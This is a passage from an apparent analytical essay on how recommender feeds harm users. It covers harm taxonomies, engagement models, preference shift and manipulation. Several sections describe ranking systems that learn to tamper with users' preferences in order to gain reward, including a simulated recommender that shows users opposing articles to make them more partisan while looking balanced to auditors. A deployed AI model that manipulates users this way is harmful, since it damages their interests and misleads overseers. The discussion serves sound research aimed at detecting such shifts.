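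The girl's feed would also count as an error if the app had a rule against promoting extreme dieting, but not otherwise. A company can therefore influence how others classify a harm through the policies it writes.

The largest scheme, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), is a taxonomy built from other taxonomies. It draws 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including the papers by Shelby and Abercrombie. The fourth and current version of the database came out in December 2025. The first had about 770 risks from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

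Slattery and colleagues classify every risk under two schemes. One is based on whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the result is intended, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. The other groups risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. To build each scheme, the team took an existing taxonomy, tried to fit the risks into it, and changed it where they didn't fit.

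The girl's case is hard to classify in both schemes. The harm is clearly unintended and occurs after release, but its cause could be the app's choices or the interaction between the app and the girl. A coder who blames the app would place the case among unintended harms that AI systems cause after release, which make up 14% of the database. Blaming the interaction would instead place it in a group that makes up 2% and also includes risks whose cause is unclear.

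Three subdomains might fit the case under the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. "Exposure to toxic content" fits the starvation diaries but not the workouts and recipes that led to them. "Overreliance and unsafe use" is about people who trust an AI system too much or treat it as human, and the girl does neither. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" comes closest, but its definition covers people who hand over important decisions, or systems whose decisions reduce people's control. The wording suits a chatbot better than a feed, perhaps because the team began with a taxonomy of the risks of language models, which are programs that generate text. A coder has to choose one subdomain, because each risk in the database goes only into the most relevant one.

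The sources behind the database cover, on average, only 8 of its 24 subdomains. More than three quarters cover AI system safety, which includes AI systems that pursue their own goals. For an early version of the database, MIT IDE, a research centre at the university, reported that only about 40% covered misinformation. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because system safety has six subdomains and misinformation has two, so a document has more ways to count as covering safety.

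### Classifying harms by what is wrong with them

Philosophers have raised six main concerns about recommender systems, the broader family of software that includes ranking systems: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and effects on society. For each concern, we can ask whether the system makes someone worse off or violates their rights, and whether it has already done so or has only created a risk.

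The girl's case raises concerns about content and about autonomy. She is already worse off, while other girls who have just watched their first workout video are not. But the app may be exposing them to a risk, and that can wrong them even if nothing bad follows, just as a negligent surgeon wrongs a patient who recovers. An auditor who accepts this can object to a feed before anyone falls ill, which is harder with a scheme built from reported incidents.

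Much of this literature covers only the person who receives the recommendations. Less of it covers other people the recommendations affect, such as those who make the videos or a younger sister who copies what she sees the recipient do at dinner.

### What the disagreements cost

All these schemes cover the girl's case, even though she chose to watch. Most also have a category for lost agency or autonomy that seems to fit it, but they define that category differently. Abercrombie and colleagues mean a loss of the ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals. Shelby and colleagues include software that sorts people into profiles and so affects their access to basic services, which is unrelated to diet videos. Slattery and colleagues complain that researchers use the same word for different problems, and "agency" is a good example.

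The case doesn't fit neatly into one category because its most important feature is the drift from workout videos to videos about starvation. A toxic content category describes individual videos, and one for damaged health describes the result. Only the "rabbit hole" describes the sequence, and Saurwein and Spencer‐Smith mention it as one of several examples of reinforcement.

This matters when someone counts cases. Suppose a regulator investigates any category that gets 50 complaints in a month, and 90 families report cases like the girl's that month. If staff file 30 as toxic content, 30 as damage to health and 30 as compulsive use, no category reaches 50 and the regulator doesn't investigate. Allowing several labels for each case would fix this, but anyone who added up the categories would then count the same girl three times. Staff may also disagree about the labels. Slattery and colleagues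 have not tested whether independent users would classify a new risk in the same way, and Abercrombie and colleagues had tested their scheme only within their own group.

The choice of category also affects what an auditor tests. An auditor looking for toxic content might check a sample of 1,000 videos against the app's rules and pass nearly all of them. To find the drift, the auditor would have to set up accounts that behave like the girl's, record what share of each day's videos is about dieting, and compare the results with those from accounts that begin with, say, football.

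A regulator could also choose the wrong remedy. Saurwein and Spencer‐Smith argue that companies have good reason to fix errors themselves, since they can't expand without automation that works. Companies have mixed motives about reinforcement, because extreme content can be profitable until it drives users away. Companies have least reason to give up platform power, so Saurwein and Spencer‐Smith think outside regulation is justified there. If a company persuades a regulator to call the girl's feed an error, it has also given the regulator a reason to let it fix the feed itself. Leaving the fix to the company would be a mistake if the drift happens because dieting videos keep teenagers watching.

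### Indirect harms by pathway

It may be more useful to classify indirect harms by what the ranking system changes first. The table lists six pathways classified this way, with the evidence that would show each one is occurring.

| What changes | Mechanism | Who is harmed | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's habits | The feed rewards frequent checking or long viewing until the user does it without deciding to | The user, through lost sleep or time, and perhaps family | An experiment that randomly changes people's feeds and records how long they spend on the app, how they sleep and whether they fail when they try to cut down |
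| The user's wants | Repeated exposure changes what the user likes or aims for | The user, if the new want is bad for them or they would have rejected it beforehand | Measurements of what people want before and after a random change of feed, repeated once everyone has the same feed again |
| Beliefs | The feed shows false or one-sided claims more often than the user would otherwise meet them | The user, and anyone affected by the user's decisions | A random change of feed, followed by questions with known answers |
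| Relations between people | The feed favours hostile posts, or makes hostile people seem typical | The targets of hostility, including people who don't use the app | A random change of feed for whole groups of acquaintances, followed by measures of harassment and trust |
| Content makers' incentives | Posts that suit the weights reach more people, so makers produce more of them | Audiences, and makers who lose reach because they won't adapt | A comparison of what the same people post before and after a change of weights, set against a platform that changed nothing |
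| Institutions | Parties, newspapers or schools reorganise around what feeds reward | Everyone who depends on them, including people who don't use the app | A comparison of places where the platform arrived at different times, plus records of why institutions changed course |

The girl's case begins with a change in her habits or her wants. She may watch the diaries without wanting to be thin, or she may have come to want it, and it is hard to know which without asking her. If the videos also convince her that fasting for days is safe, they have changed her beliefs too. A case can fit more than one row because each row has its own test, and an auditor can run several.

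An algorithm's effect on content makers' incentives is easy to overlook because the person harmed may never see the cause. Saurwein and Spencer‐Smith describe how Facebook gave video higher priority in its feed in 2015, and publishers moved staff and money into making it. When Facebook lowered video's priority three years later, the same publishers laid off their video staff. Ranking could shape diet videos in a similar way. If extreme diet diaries hold viewers longer than sensible recipes, recipe makers have a reason to become more extreme, and a girl who joins the app next year will find more of these diaries.

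The last two pathways are also the hardest to test, because they affect all users at once, so experiments that compare two groups with different feeds can't detect them. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence, since other things may have changed at the same time.

### Proven and conjectured harms

One criticism of long lists of harms is that they mix proven harms with speculative ones. "Filter bubbles", in which people see only what matches their existing beliefs, are an example. The MIT definitions describe them as a result of AI-generated misinformation and don't mention any doubts about them. Yet Saurwein and Spencer‐Smith had already reported in 2021 that studies found filter bubbles had a limited effect where people still used a variety of other media.

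The way people compile these lists strengthens the complaint. Of the 74 documents that Slattery and colleagues used, 32 did not describe their methods in any detail, and only 12 defined risk. Many of the 1,725 entries describe much the same risk in different words, because the team copied each document's descriptions. A risk may appear 50 times just because it is popular with authors. The database also has no information on how likely or serious each risk is.

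Defenders can reply that a list of harms is a guide to where to look, and that leaving out everything unproven would defeat its purpose. Nobody will test a feed for drift if drift is not on the list. Shelby and colleagues warn against using their taxonomy only to add up how much harm a system might do. The MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps a separate tracker of reported incidents and a survey of which risks experts expect to be most severe. It also publishes guidance asking AI assistants to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks.

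Abercrombie and colleagues address this more directly by labelling every harm in an incident as either actual or potential. This helps less with indirect harms than with others. They count a harm as actual if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, so a newspaper story about a girl who developed an eating disorder after months on a video app would probably qualify. Even if she was clearly ill, it could still be uncertain whether the app contributed, since she might have searched for the diaries because she was already ill.

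Each entry in a list of indirect harms therefore needs two labels, one for whether the harm happened and one for whether the system caused it. Medical records could show whether the girl was ill, but not whether her feed caused her illness.

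## How ranking can change what people want, and when that is a harm

The app's records contain only what the 15-year-old girl did as she moved from workout videos to starvation diaries, so they can't show whether she came to want to be thin. A feed that ranks by behaviour can therefore miss what people want or change it.

### Why clicks are a poor guide to wants

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Companies that run feeds make the same inference from what users view. They could ask users instead, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) says companies have largely given up on users' ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. That is a poor reason to drop ratings if a company wants to know whether people are glad they clicked, rather than only whether they will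 click.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies to feeds an objection that the economist Amartya Sen made to revealed preference in the 1970s. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether he is enjoying a treat or ashamed of having bought another packet. Sen thought we would need other evidence, such as talking to him. Brown then imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The feed records the same twelve seconds whether she likes such videos, stopped only because this one was eye-catching and thought it a waste of time, hated it, or was distracted when her husband started talking to her.

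*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this complaint into a mathematical model in which each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, and the model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. When an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically moves on to the next item, so system 2 can close the app only after an item that does not appeal to system 1.

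The key quantity is what they call moreishness, *p*, the probability that an item appeals to system 1. Three other numbers describe system 2. After each item it is still interested with probability *q*, so on average it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items. Each of those items is worth *v* on average, and *W* is what the user would gain by doing something else instead. Once system 2 has had enough, the user still sits through another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average before system 1 lets go. Those items give her nothing, and each costs her *W*. Adding the two stretches together gives:

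expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 never opens the app. The table shows this calculation for invented values, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1 throughout.

| Feed | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish (*p* = 0.8) | 14 | 6 |
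| More moreish still (*p* = 0.9) | 19 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate (*p* = 10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer (*q* = 0.95, *p* = 0) | 20 | 20 |

The last two feeds both double the length of a session. One also doubles the user's benefit and the other reduces it to zero, but a company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a company can change, the feed with the most engagement leaves the user with no benefit. If the company makes the feed any more moreish, she quits, so the company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse for no visible reason.

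The company in this model cares only about its users' welfare, but it harms them because it misreads their behaviour. A well-meaning volunteer who wrote software to re-rank the feed from the same data would make the same mistake. However, if content that is hard to stop watching is also more enjoyable, some of it makes users better off, and the harm begins only when the company keeps pushing for longer sessions.

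This model explains how a feed can waste the user's evening. But it treats her wants as fixed, so it can't explain how she might come to want a different kind of evening.

### How a system can gain by changing people

What people do also affects what they want. Someone who watches cookery videos every night for a month may end up caring about cookery. Many ranking methods ignore this. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) examines a common one, the contextual bandit, which tries out items and learns from the responses while assuming that each user's tastes are fixed. If recommendations alter those tastes, the algorithm keeps changing what it is trying to learn. Nobody intends this, and any improvement in the algorithm's performance is accidental.

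A system that plans ahead can systematically gain clicks by changing what a user wants. Suppose a feed shows a user one item in each of four rounds. She clicks on an item about topic A with probability 0.6 in every round. For topic B, the probability starts at 0.5 but rises by 0.1 each time the feed shows B, because her interest grows. A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.6 with 0.5 and shows A. Since it never shows B, the probability for B stays at 0.5, and the system shows A in all four rounds, for an expected 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 clicks. A system that plans over all four rounds shows B every time, for an expected 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.6 clicks.

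The planning system accepts fewer clicks in the first round to make the user more likely to click later. This increases total clicks only if the system plans far enough ahead. Over two rounds, A gets 1.2 clicks and B gets 1.1, and over three they tie at 1.8. By the end of the fourth round, the user's chance of clicking on B has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. No engineer asked for that change, and the calculation would be the same whether B was astronomy or extreme dieting.

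Short-sighted systems can change people just as much. If B had started at 0.65, the one-step system would have shown it in every round, and her interest would have grown in the same way.

X's published scoring formula adds up predicted responses to one post at a time, so it is more like the one-step system. Planning systems usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes growing interest in using reinforcement learning for recommendations, including work led by YouTube and Meta.

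### Hidden incentives and user tampering

Building only short-sighted systems may not remove the incentive to change users, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A distributional shift is a change in the data a program encounters, and it is auto-induced if the program's own behaviour causes it. A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users, but also if users change so that their clicks are easier to predict, or if the unpredictable ones leave. Some auto-induced shifts are welcome, such as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions.

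In this literature, a program has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues tested whether programs that count only their immediate reward would ignore an incentive to give up some reward now for more later. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that counts only the current round should therefore defect, and with a basic training method the programs did.

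The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward. One likely reason is that copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores by the next selection. A company would be doing something similar if it ran several versions of a feed for a month and kept the one with the most engagement. Each version might be designed to optimise only the next step, but the company would be selecting the version whose users had changed in the ways that most increased engagement.

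Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that every article shown at the top increases a reader's interest in its topic, so the simulation isn't evidence that real articles do this. Among programs with an accuracy above 60%, population-based training made readers' interests shift faster and further. Less accurate programs caused less change with this training than without it. The researchers tried rotating programs between separate groups of readers, so that no program would benefit from changes it had caused. That worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

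*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a test for whether a system is exploiting its power to change people. User tampering is "learnable" if a system could increase its reward by influencing a user's hidden interests. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on interests.

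By this definition, the four-round planner is tampering with the user. It shows B, but would show A if B's probability stayed at 0.5 however often B appeared. The one-step system isn't tampering, because it shows A whether or not showing B changes B's probability. When B starts at 0.65, the one-step system shows B in both cases, so it still isn't tampering, even though it changes the user a great deal. The definition covers only systems whose choices depend on their power to change people. Someone worried about the girl's diet videos should also worry about systems that change people without meeting the definition.

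Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a system to recommend 30 political articles in a row to simulated users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each article. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side strengthens people's preference for their own side, which some studies of social media support. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, which can rise to 75%, and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. The trained system used about the first quarter of the session to estimate what left-wing users liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles they were unlikely to click on, which made them more partisan and so more likely to click on left-wing articles later. It also tampered with the preferences of right-wing users, but not with those of the centrist.

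The strategy is disturbing because it looks benign from outside. An auditor who saw a left-wing user being shown a series of right-wing articles might praise the feed for its balance.

### Checking for preference shifts before release

A preference shift is a change that a system's choices cause in what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate such shifts before they release a ranking system. In their method, the researchers first train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model estimates what each user currently prefers and how the next set of items will change those preferences. The researchers then run the new ranking system on these modelled users and track how their preferences change.

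They list a few preference shifts that they are willing to treat as safe and flag anything far from them, rather than trying to define a good shift. Their reference points are the preferences the user started with and those she would have developed if a feed had shown her items at random. They call the changes under the random feed "natural" preference shifts. To measure how far a system has moved her, they estimate how much she would have valued the items she chose under each set of reference preferences.

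The table gives the results for 1,000 simulated sessions. The penalised system also plans ahead, but its objective includes the two reference scores.

| Whose preferences score the chosen items | Short-sighted system | Planning system | Penalised planning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those she would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

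The planning system gets the most engagement, but from items the users would originally have valued at roughly nothing. The penalty largely fixes this. It also reduces engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised planner, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that few companies would accept voluntarily. Compared with the short-sighted system, which is closer to what many companies have now, the loss is only about 8%.

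Their method has to work from behaviour, because a real company can't observe preferences. When they trained the penalised system entirely on modelled users and then tested it on the "true" simulated ones, it did almost as well. That is encouraging, but the true users were also invented, and the researchers had to assume they roughly knew how people with given preferences choose between items. They also picked a setting in which a planning system would gain by shifting people's preferences. The random feed is also a strange idea of what is natural, because nobody's tastes have ever developed by sampling everything at random.

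### Do feeds make people more predictable?

The best-known version of this worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Carroll's co-authors. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Russell argued in 2019 that a recommender can predict people's behaviour better by making them more predictable.

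Russell's claim is right about a system rewarded for accurate predictions, like the one on Krueger's simulated news site. Most feeds maximise engagement instead, and a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but produces no engagement. In the four-round example, the two goals coincide because the user's chance of clicking on topic B rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes her both more engaged and easier to predict. But if a feed raises her chance of clicking on some topic from 0.1 to 0.5, it gains clicks while she becomes much harder to predict. It would be more accurate to say that feeds gain by making people easier to engage, which sometimes makes them more predictable.

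Carroll and colleagues built a version of Russell's claim into their simulation. The simulated users choose more consistently when they have certain preferences, and the planning system moves them towards such preferences because consistent users are easier to satisfy. The simulation shows how Russell's mechanism would work if real people behaved this way, but it cannot show whether they do.

A company's own data may not show whether its ranking system changed what users want. If a feed's predictions improve over a year, the system may have learned more about its users, the users may have changed for other reasons, or the system may have trained them to behave in ways that suit its objective. *Solutions to preference manipulation* points out that these explanations are difficult to tell apart when the system keeps learning.

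### Simulations and field evidence

All the results on preference shift described so far come from mathematics or simulated users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. They cite evidence that changing what people see can change their behaviour, mood and beliefs, and their sources on preferences include a 2013 study by Adomavicius and colleagues of anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a number they have been shown. Researchers have also measured changes in political opinion among X users after changing their feeds. This is better evidence that feeds can change minds than any simulation provides, but an opinion about a policy is not quite the same as a want, and a few weeks of data can't show whether a feed reshapes someone's tastes over years.

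*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) explains that long experiments are rare because platforms restrict access. The field studies it reviews have conflicting results even on what people consume. In some, recommendations led individuals to try a wider range of things but concentrated total demand on a few popular items. In others, including one by Holtz and colleagues on listening habits, recommendations narrowed what individuals chose.

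In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues based on real Amazon purchases, the feedback loop broadened what individuals bought but concentrated total sales. A few months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) partly reversed the finding about individuals. It used Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm to test eight ranking methods over two simulated years, and varied how often people followed recommendations, from never to always. At the end, those who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm, but within each group variety fell steadily from month to month.

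Barlacchi and colleagues blame the feedback loop for this decline. That can't be the whole explanation, because variety also fell when nobody followed any recommendations. When their simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of the options they consider are things they have already chosen most often, which would tend to narrow their consumption even without an algorithm. The study is therefore weak evidence that recommendations narrow people's habits, and even weaker evidence about what people want.

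Many of these models also assume that users go along with whatever the feed does to them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, clicking on an item pulls a person's opinion towards it, but her original opinion and her friends also influence her. For example, suppose someone has no friends in the network, and after each click her new opinion is 40% her original view, 30% her latest view and 30% the recommended item. Put her original view at 0, and let the feed always recommend items at 1. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at about 0.43. If she then stops clicking, it falls to about 0.18 after one round and 0.08 after two, and continues towards 0.

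A "reactive" user in this model lowers her chance of clicking whenever she notices that she has drifted too far from her original view. This limits the drift, but if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from hers, her chance of clicking eventually shrinks to zero. She protects her opinions by more or less giving up on the feed, which can still influence her through friends who keep clicking. The model assumes that she notices she is changing and that her original view always pulls her back, so it is probably too optimistic about a 15-year-old. Still, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh are right that users' reactions matter, and a simulation that leaves them out will overstate the power of feeds.

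### When is a new want a harm?

Even if better evidence showed that feeds change what people want, that would not show that they harm anyone. Schools change what people want on purpose, and friends, books and children change it too. If a boy rates an evening at the piano at −2, compared with 0 for doing nothing, and rates it at 9 after a year of lessons, few people would say that his teacher had harmed him.

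The usual way to judge harm is to ask whether someone is worse off than they would otherwise have been. If being well off depends partly on getting what we want, then changing someone's wants also changes the standard for judging the result. A later paper by Carroll and colleagues, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), formalises this problem. In the standard model of an AI system's decisions, one fixed function assigns a reward to everything that happens. In their version, called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the function depends on a variable θ that stands for the person's current wants, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same evening at the piano can then get one score under the person's original wants and another under their changed wants, and the model doesn't determine which score to use.

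#### The earlier self's wants

One answer is that a change is harmful if the person would have objected to it beforehand. This fits many complaints about feeds. The girl who looked up a workout video would probably have been horrified to learn where it would lead. Another advantage of this test is that it relies on the person's judgment before the system could influence it.

But the boy would have objected to the piano lessons, so this test would count them as a harm. A feed designed to pass the test would try to keep people's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues reject that aim in their 2022 paper, even though they use starting preferences as one of their reference points.

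Existing wants can also result from deprivation. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as unjust. A government guided only by their earlier wants would have had little reason to run the programme.

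#### The later self's wants

Perhaps we should instead ask the person afterwards whether they are glad of the change. The boy is now glad of his lessons, and the women might be glad they learned to demand clean water. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes a similar condition, called reflective endorsement, in its proposal for governing how AI systems influence people. At the end of a chosen period, the person should not look back and wish things had gone differently.

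However, a system can pass this test by changing people thoroughly enough. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has no complaints, even though he is still hungry. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants shrink to fit what they can get without their choosing it. Similarly, a man who once loved long novels may be content with one-minute videos after his feed has left him unable to enjoy anything longer.

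The answer also depends on when we ask. After two months of starvation diaries, the girl might defend what the feed has done for her, but two years later, in good health, she might call it the worst thing that ever happened to her. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their condition depends on the chosen end date, but they don't say how to choose it.

Developers already choose which of people's wants their systems favour, often without noticing. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary of the 2024 paper, systems that learn by imitating people favour the wants people had early on, while systems trained on people's ratings favour the wants people have after using the system. Recommenders favour whatever people want at the moment.

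One possible safeguard is to require both selves to agree. The 2024 paper considers a strict version, which accepts a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of wants the person might have. The piano lessons fail, since the boy began by rating them below doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes, because it is as good as itself. Kanwal and Tran object that a system following this rule would often do nothing, which makes the rule of little use for running a feed.

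#### Wants that people want to have

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. An addict may want a drug and also wish that he didn't. Frankfurt calls this wish a second-order desire, and on his account the addict who gives in to the craving is estranged from himself. This suggests that a change is harmful if it leaves people with wants they would rather not have. By this test, a feed that leaves someone craving gossip she despises has harmed her, while the boy who is glad to have become a pianist is unharmed.

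Brown uses Frankfurt's idea to explain authenticity rather than harm, and argues that feeds threaten authenticity because clicks are such weak evidence of people's second-order desires. But Brown also thinks feeds can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The recommendations led her to question her sexuality, but she reached the answer herself. Her case challenges the view that it is always wrong for an algorithm to influence people's desires.

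Another of Brown's examples shows how endorsement can mislead. Farah, an invented character, is a progressive Muslim from a conservative family. Her feed keeps showing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, and she concludes that she must be behaving like one. She dislikes the idea, so she spends more time with progressive friends and less with her relatives. She fully endorses her new priorities. But she may be getting the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, in which case she has pulled away from her family because of a mistaken belief about her own behaviour.

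Kanwal and Tran's condition that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which people's wants depend would help here. It would help less with a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband and to be proud of wanting to obey. She may have no false beliefs that evidence could correct, and her first-order and second-order desires agree. People with eating disorders can also be proud of the self-denial that is making them ill. Whatever shapes first-order desires can shape second-order desires too.

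*Solutions to preference manipulation* argues that designers need to know people's meta-preferences, including which changes to their own wants they would accept. A user might welcome a feed that develops her taste in music but want it to leave her politics alone. Asking her would be clearly better than guessing from clicks. It would not solve the problem of the obedient wife, because she would presumably ask the feed to keep her as she is.

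#### A limit on influence

The last approach avoids judging wants and limits how much a system may change them. Kanwal and Tran compare a system's effect on a person with a baseline. Their "bounded influence" condition starts from the gap between the two at each time *t*:

gap(*t*) = distance between the person's expected wants at time *t* with the system and with the baseline

The system is acceptable only if the gaps add up to no more than a fixed budget *B* and no single gap is larger than a limit δ.

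In the four-round example, we can use the chance of a click on topic B as a rough measure of how much the user wants it. If the baseline is a feed that shows only A, the chance stays at 0.5. With the planning system, it is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 after successive rounds, so the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1. If *B* is 1.2 and δ is 0.25, the total stays within the budget, but the gap exceeds the limit in the third round.

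The formula has two faults even if we accept its aim. Kanwal and Tran say that δ limits the speed of change, but each gap measures how far the person has moved in total, not in the latest round. In the example she never moves by more than 0.1 at a time and still breaks the limit, while a sudden jump of 0.2 in the first round would have been allowed. The formula also takes averages before comparing them. If a system were equally likely to drive a moderate user to the far left or the far right, her expected position would still be moderate, so the gap would be zero. Both faults are easy to repair, for instance by limiting how much the gap can change from one round to the next and by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average.

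A deeper problem is that a limit on the amount of change doesn't account for its direction. A small push towards self-starvation falls within the limit, while the programme in Nussbaum's village might well exceed it. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing a system with no intervention works badly where people's existing wants already involve harms such as addiction or discrimination. They suggest choosing a baseline to suit the situation, such as comparing an educational system with a human tutor. This is sensible, but it requires deciding in advance which influences are acceptable, which is the question the limit was supposed to avoid. However, they intend the limit to work alongside four other conditions, and they leave its size open.

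#### Using the tests together

None of the four tests works alone, but each has a different weakness. A person's earlier self may reject changes that are really growth, and their later self may approve of a change only because the influence was thorough. Endorsement can rest on a mistake or an unjust upbringing, and a limit on influence can't tell good changes from bad ones. A change that fails all four tests is therefore a much stronger candidate for harm than one that fails only one. The girl's case comes close to failing all four. She would have rejected the change beforehand, and once well she would probably neither want what she had come to want nor think it worth wanting. No plausible baseline would lead a healthy teenager to the same want in two months.

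But her case doesn't really depend on these tests. Starvation damages her body whatever she wants, so if the feed caused it, the feed harmed her. The tests matter most when nothing has changed except someone's tastes. The man who now prefers one-minute videos to novels might have hated the idea ten years ago, but he doesn't mind now and rarely thinks about it. Unless he has also lost something he needs, such as the concentration to do his job, a critic can show at most that the feed changed him, and must still argue that the change made his life worse.

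## Whether a feed can manipulate people

Someone might accept that the man who gave up novels for one-minute videos is no worse off, and still object to how his feed changed him. If a friend had argued him out of novels, he could have weighed the arguments, but his feed gave him none. Influence that is objectionable because of how it works on a person is usually called manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. They disagree about what else it involves.

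### Four test cases

These invented cases bring out the disagreements:

1. **Autoplay.** When a video ends, a five-second countdown appears, and the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. The company added this feature because it makes people watch for longer.
2. **Learned outrage.** A ranking system trained to maximise engagement begins to favour posts that make people angry. Nobody at the company wanted this or has noticed it.
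3. **The low-mood advertisement.** An app infers from a woman's posts that she feels worthless this evening, and shows her an advertisement for an expensive diet plan. A label tells her, accurately, that she is seeing it because she seems to be feeling low.
4. **The vaccine button.** A health agency persuades a video app to put a button for booking a flu vaccination at the top of everyone's feed, because people tend to tap whatever comes first.

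The low-mood advertisement is plausible. In 2017 an Australian newspaper described internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them, but did not deny being able to do so.

### Influence that people don't notice

The best-known definition of manipulation in debates about technology comes from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). The paper defines manipulation as deliberate, hidden influence on a person's decisions that finds and exploits that person's weaknesses as a decision-maker. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The weaknesses include biases most people share, such as following the crowd, and personal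 vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear. Researchers still define manipulation this way, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) does so for chatbots.

On this definition the vaccine button is probably manipulative. Susser and colleagues make the same judgement about a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, because the arrangement relies on a bias and is meant to go unnoticed. They add that such manipulation may be justified. Autoplay probably isn't manipulative, since anyone can see the countdown and work out why they are still watching. Learned outrage isn't either, because nobody intends it. The low-mood advertisement also isn't manipulative, provided the woman reads and understands the label.

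The verdict on the advertisement is hard to accept, because the woman may be little better at resisting it when she knows that she feels low and that the advertiser knows it. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that manipulation need not be covert, because many of our weaknesses are just as powerful when we know about them. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, discusses two cases from other philosophers. In one, a father keeps telling his daughter how frightened her parents will be if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. In the other, an employee openly tempts a rival for promotion, who is a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Both seem to be manipulators even though they hide nothing.

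Klenk also objects that, on this definition, whether manipulation occurs depends on how alert the victim is. If a buyer sees through a car salesman's flattery, the salesman hasn't manipulated him. Susser and colleagues can reasonably call that a failed attempt. Klenk's more serious worry is that if influence stops counting as manipulation once people notice it, governments may choose to educate the public instead of restraining companies.

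### Influence that ignores reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have to do so. On this view, an app's reminders are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them even if the reminders had not shown users a reason to act.

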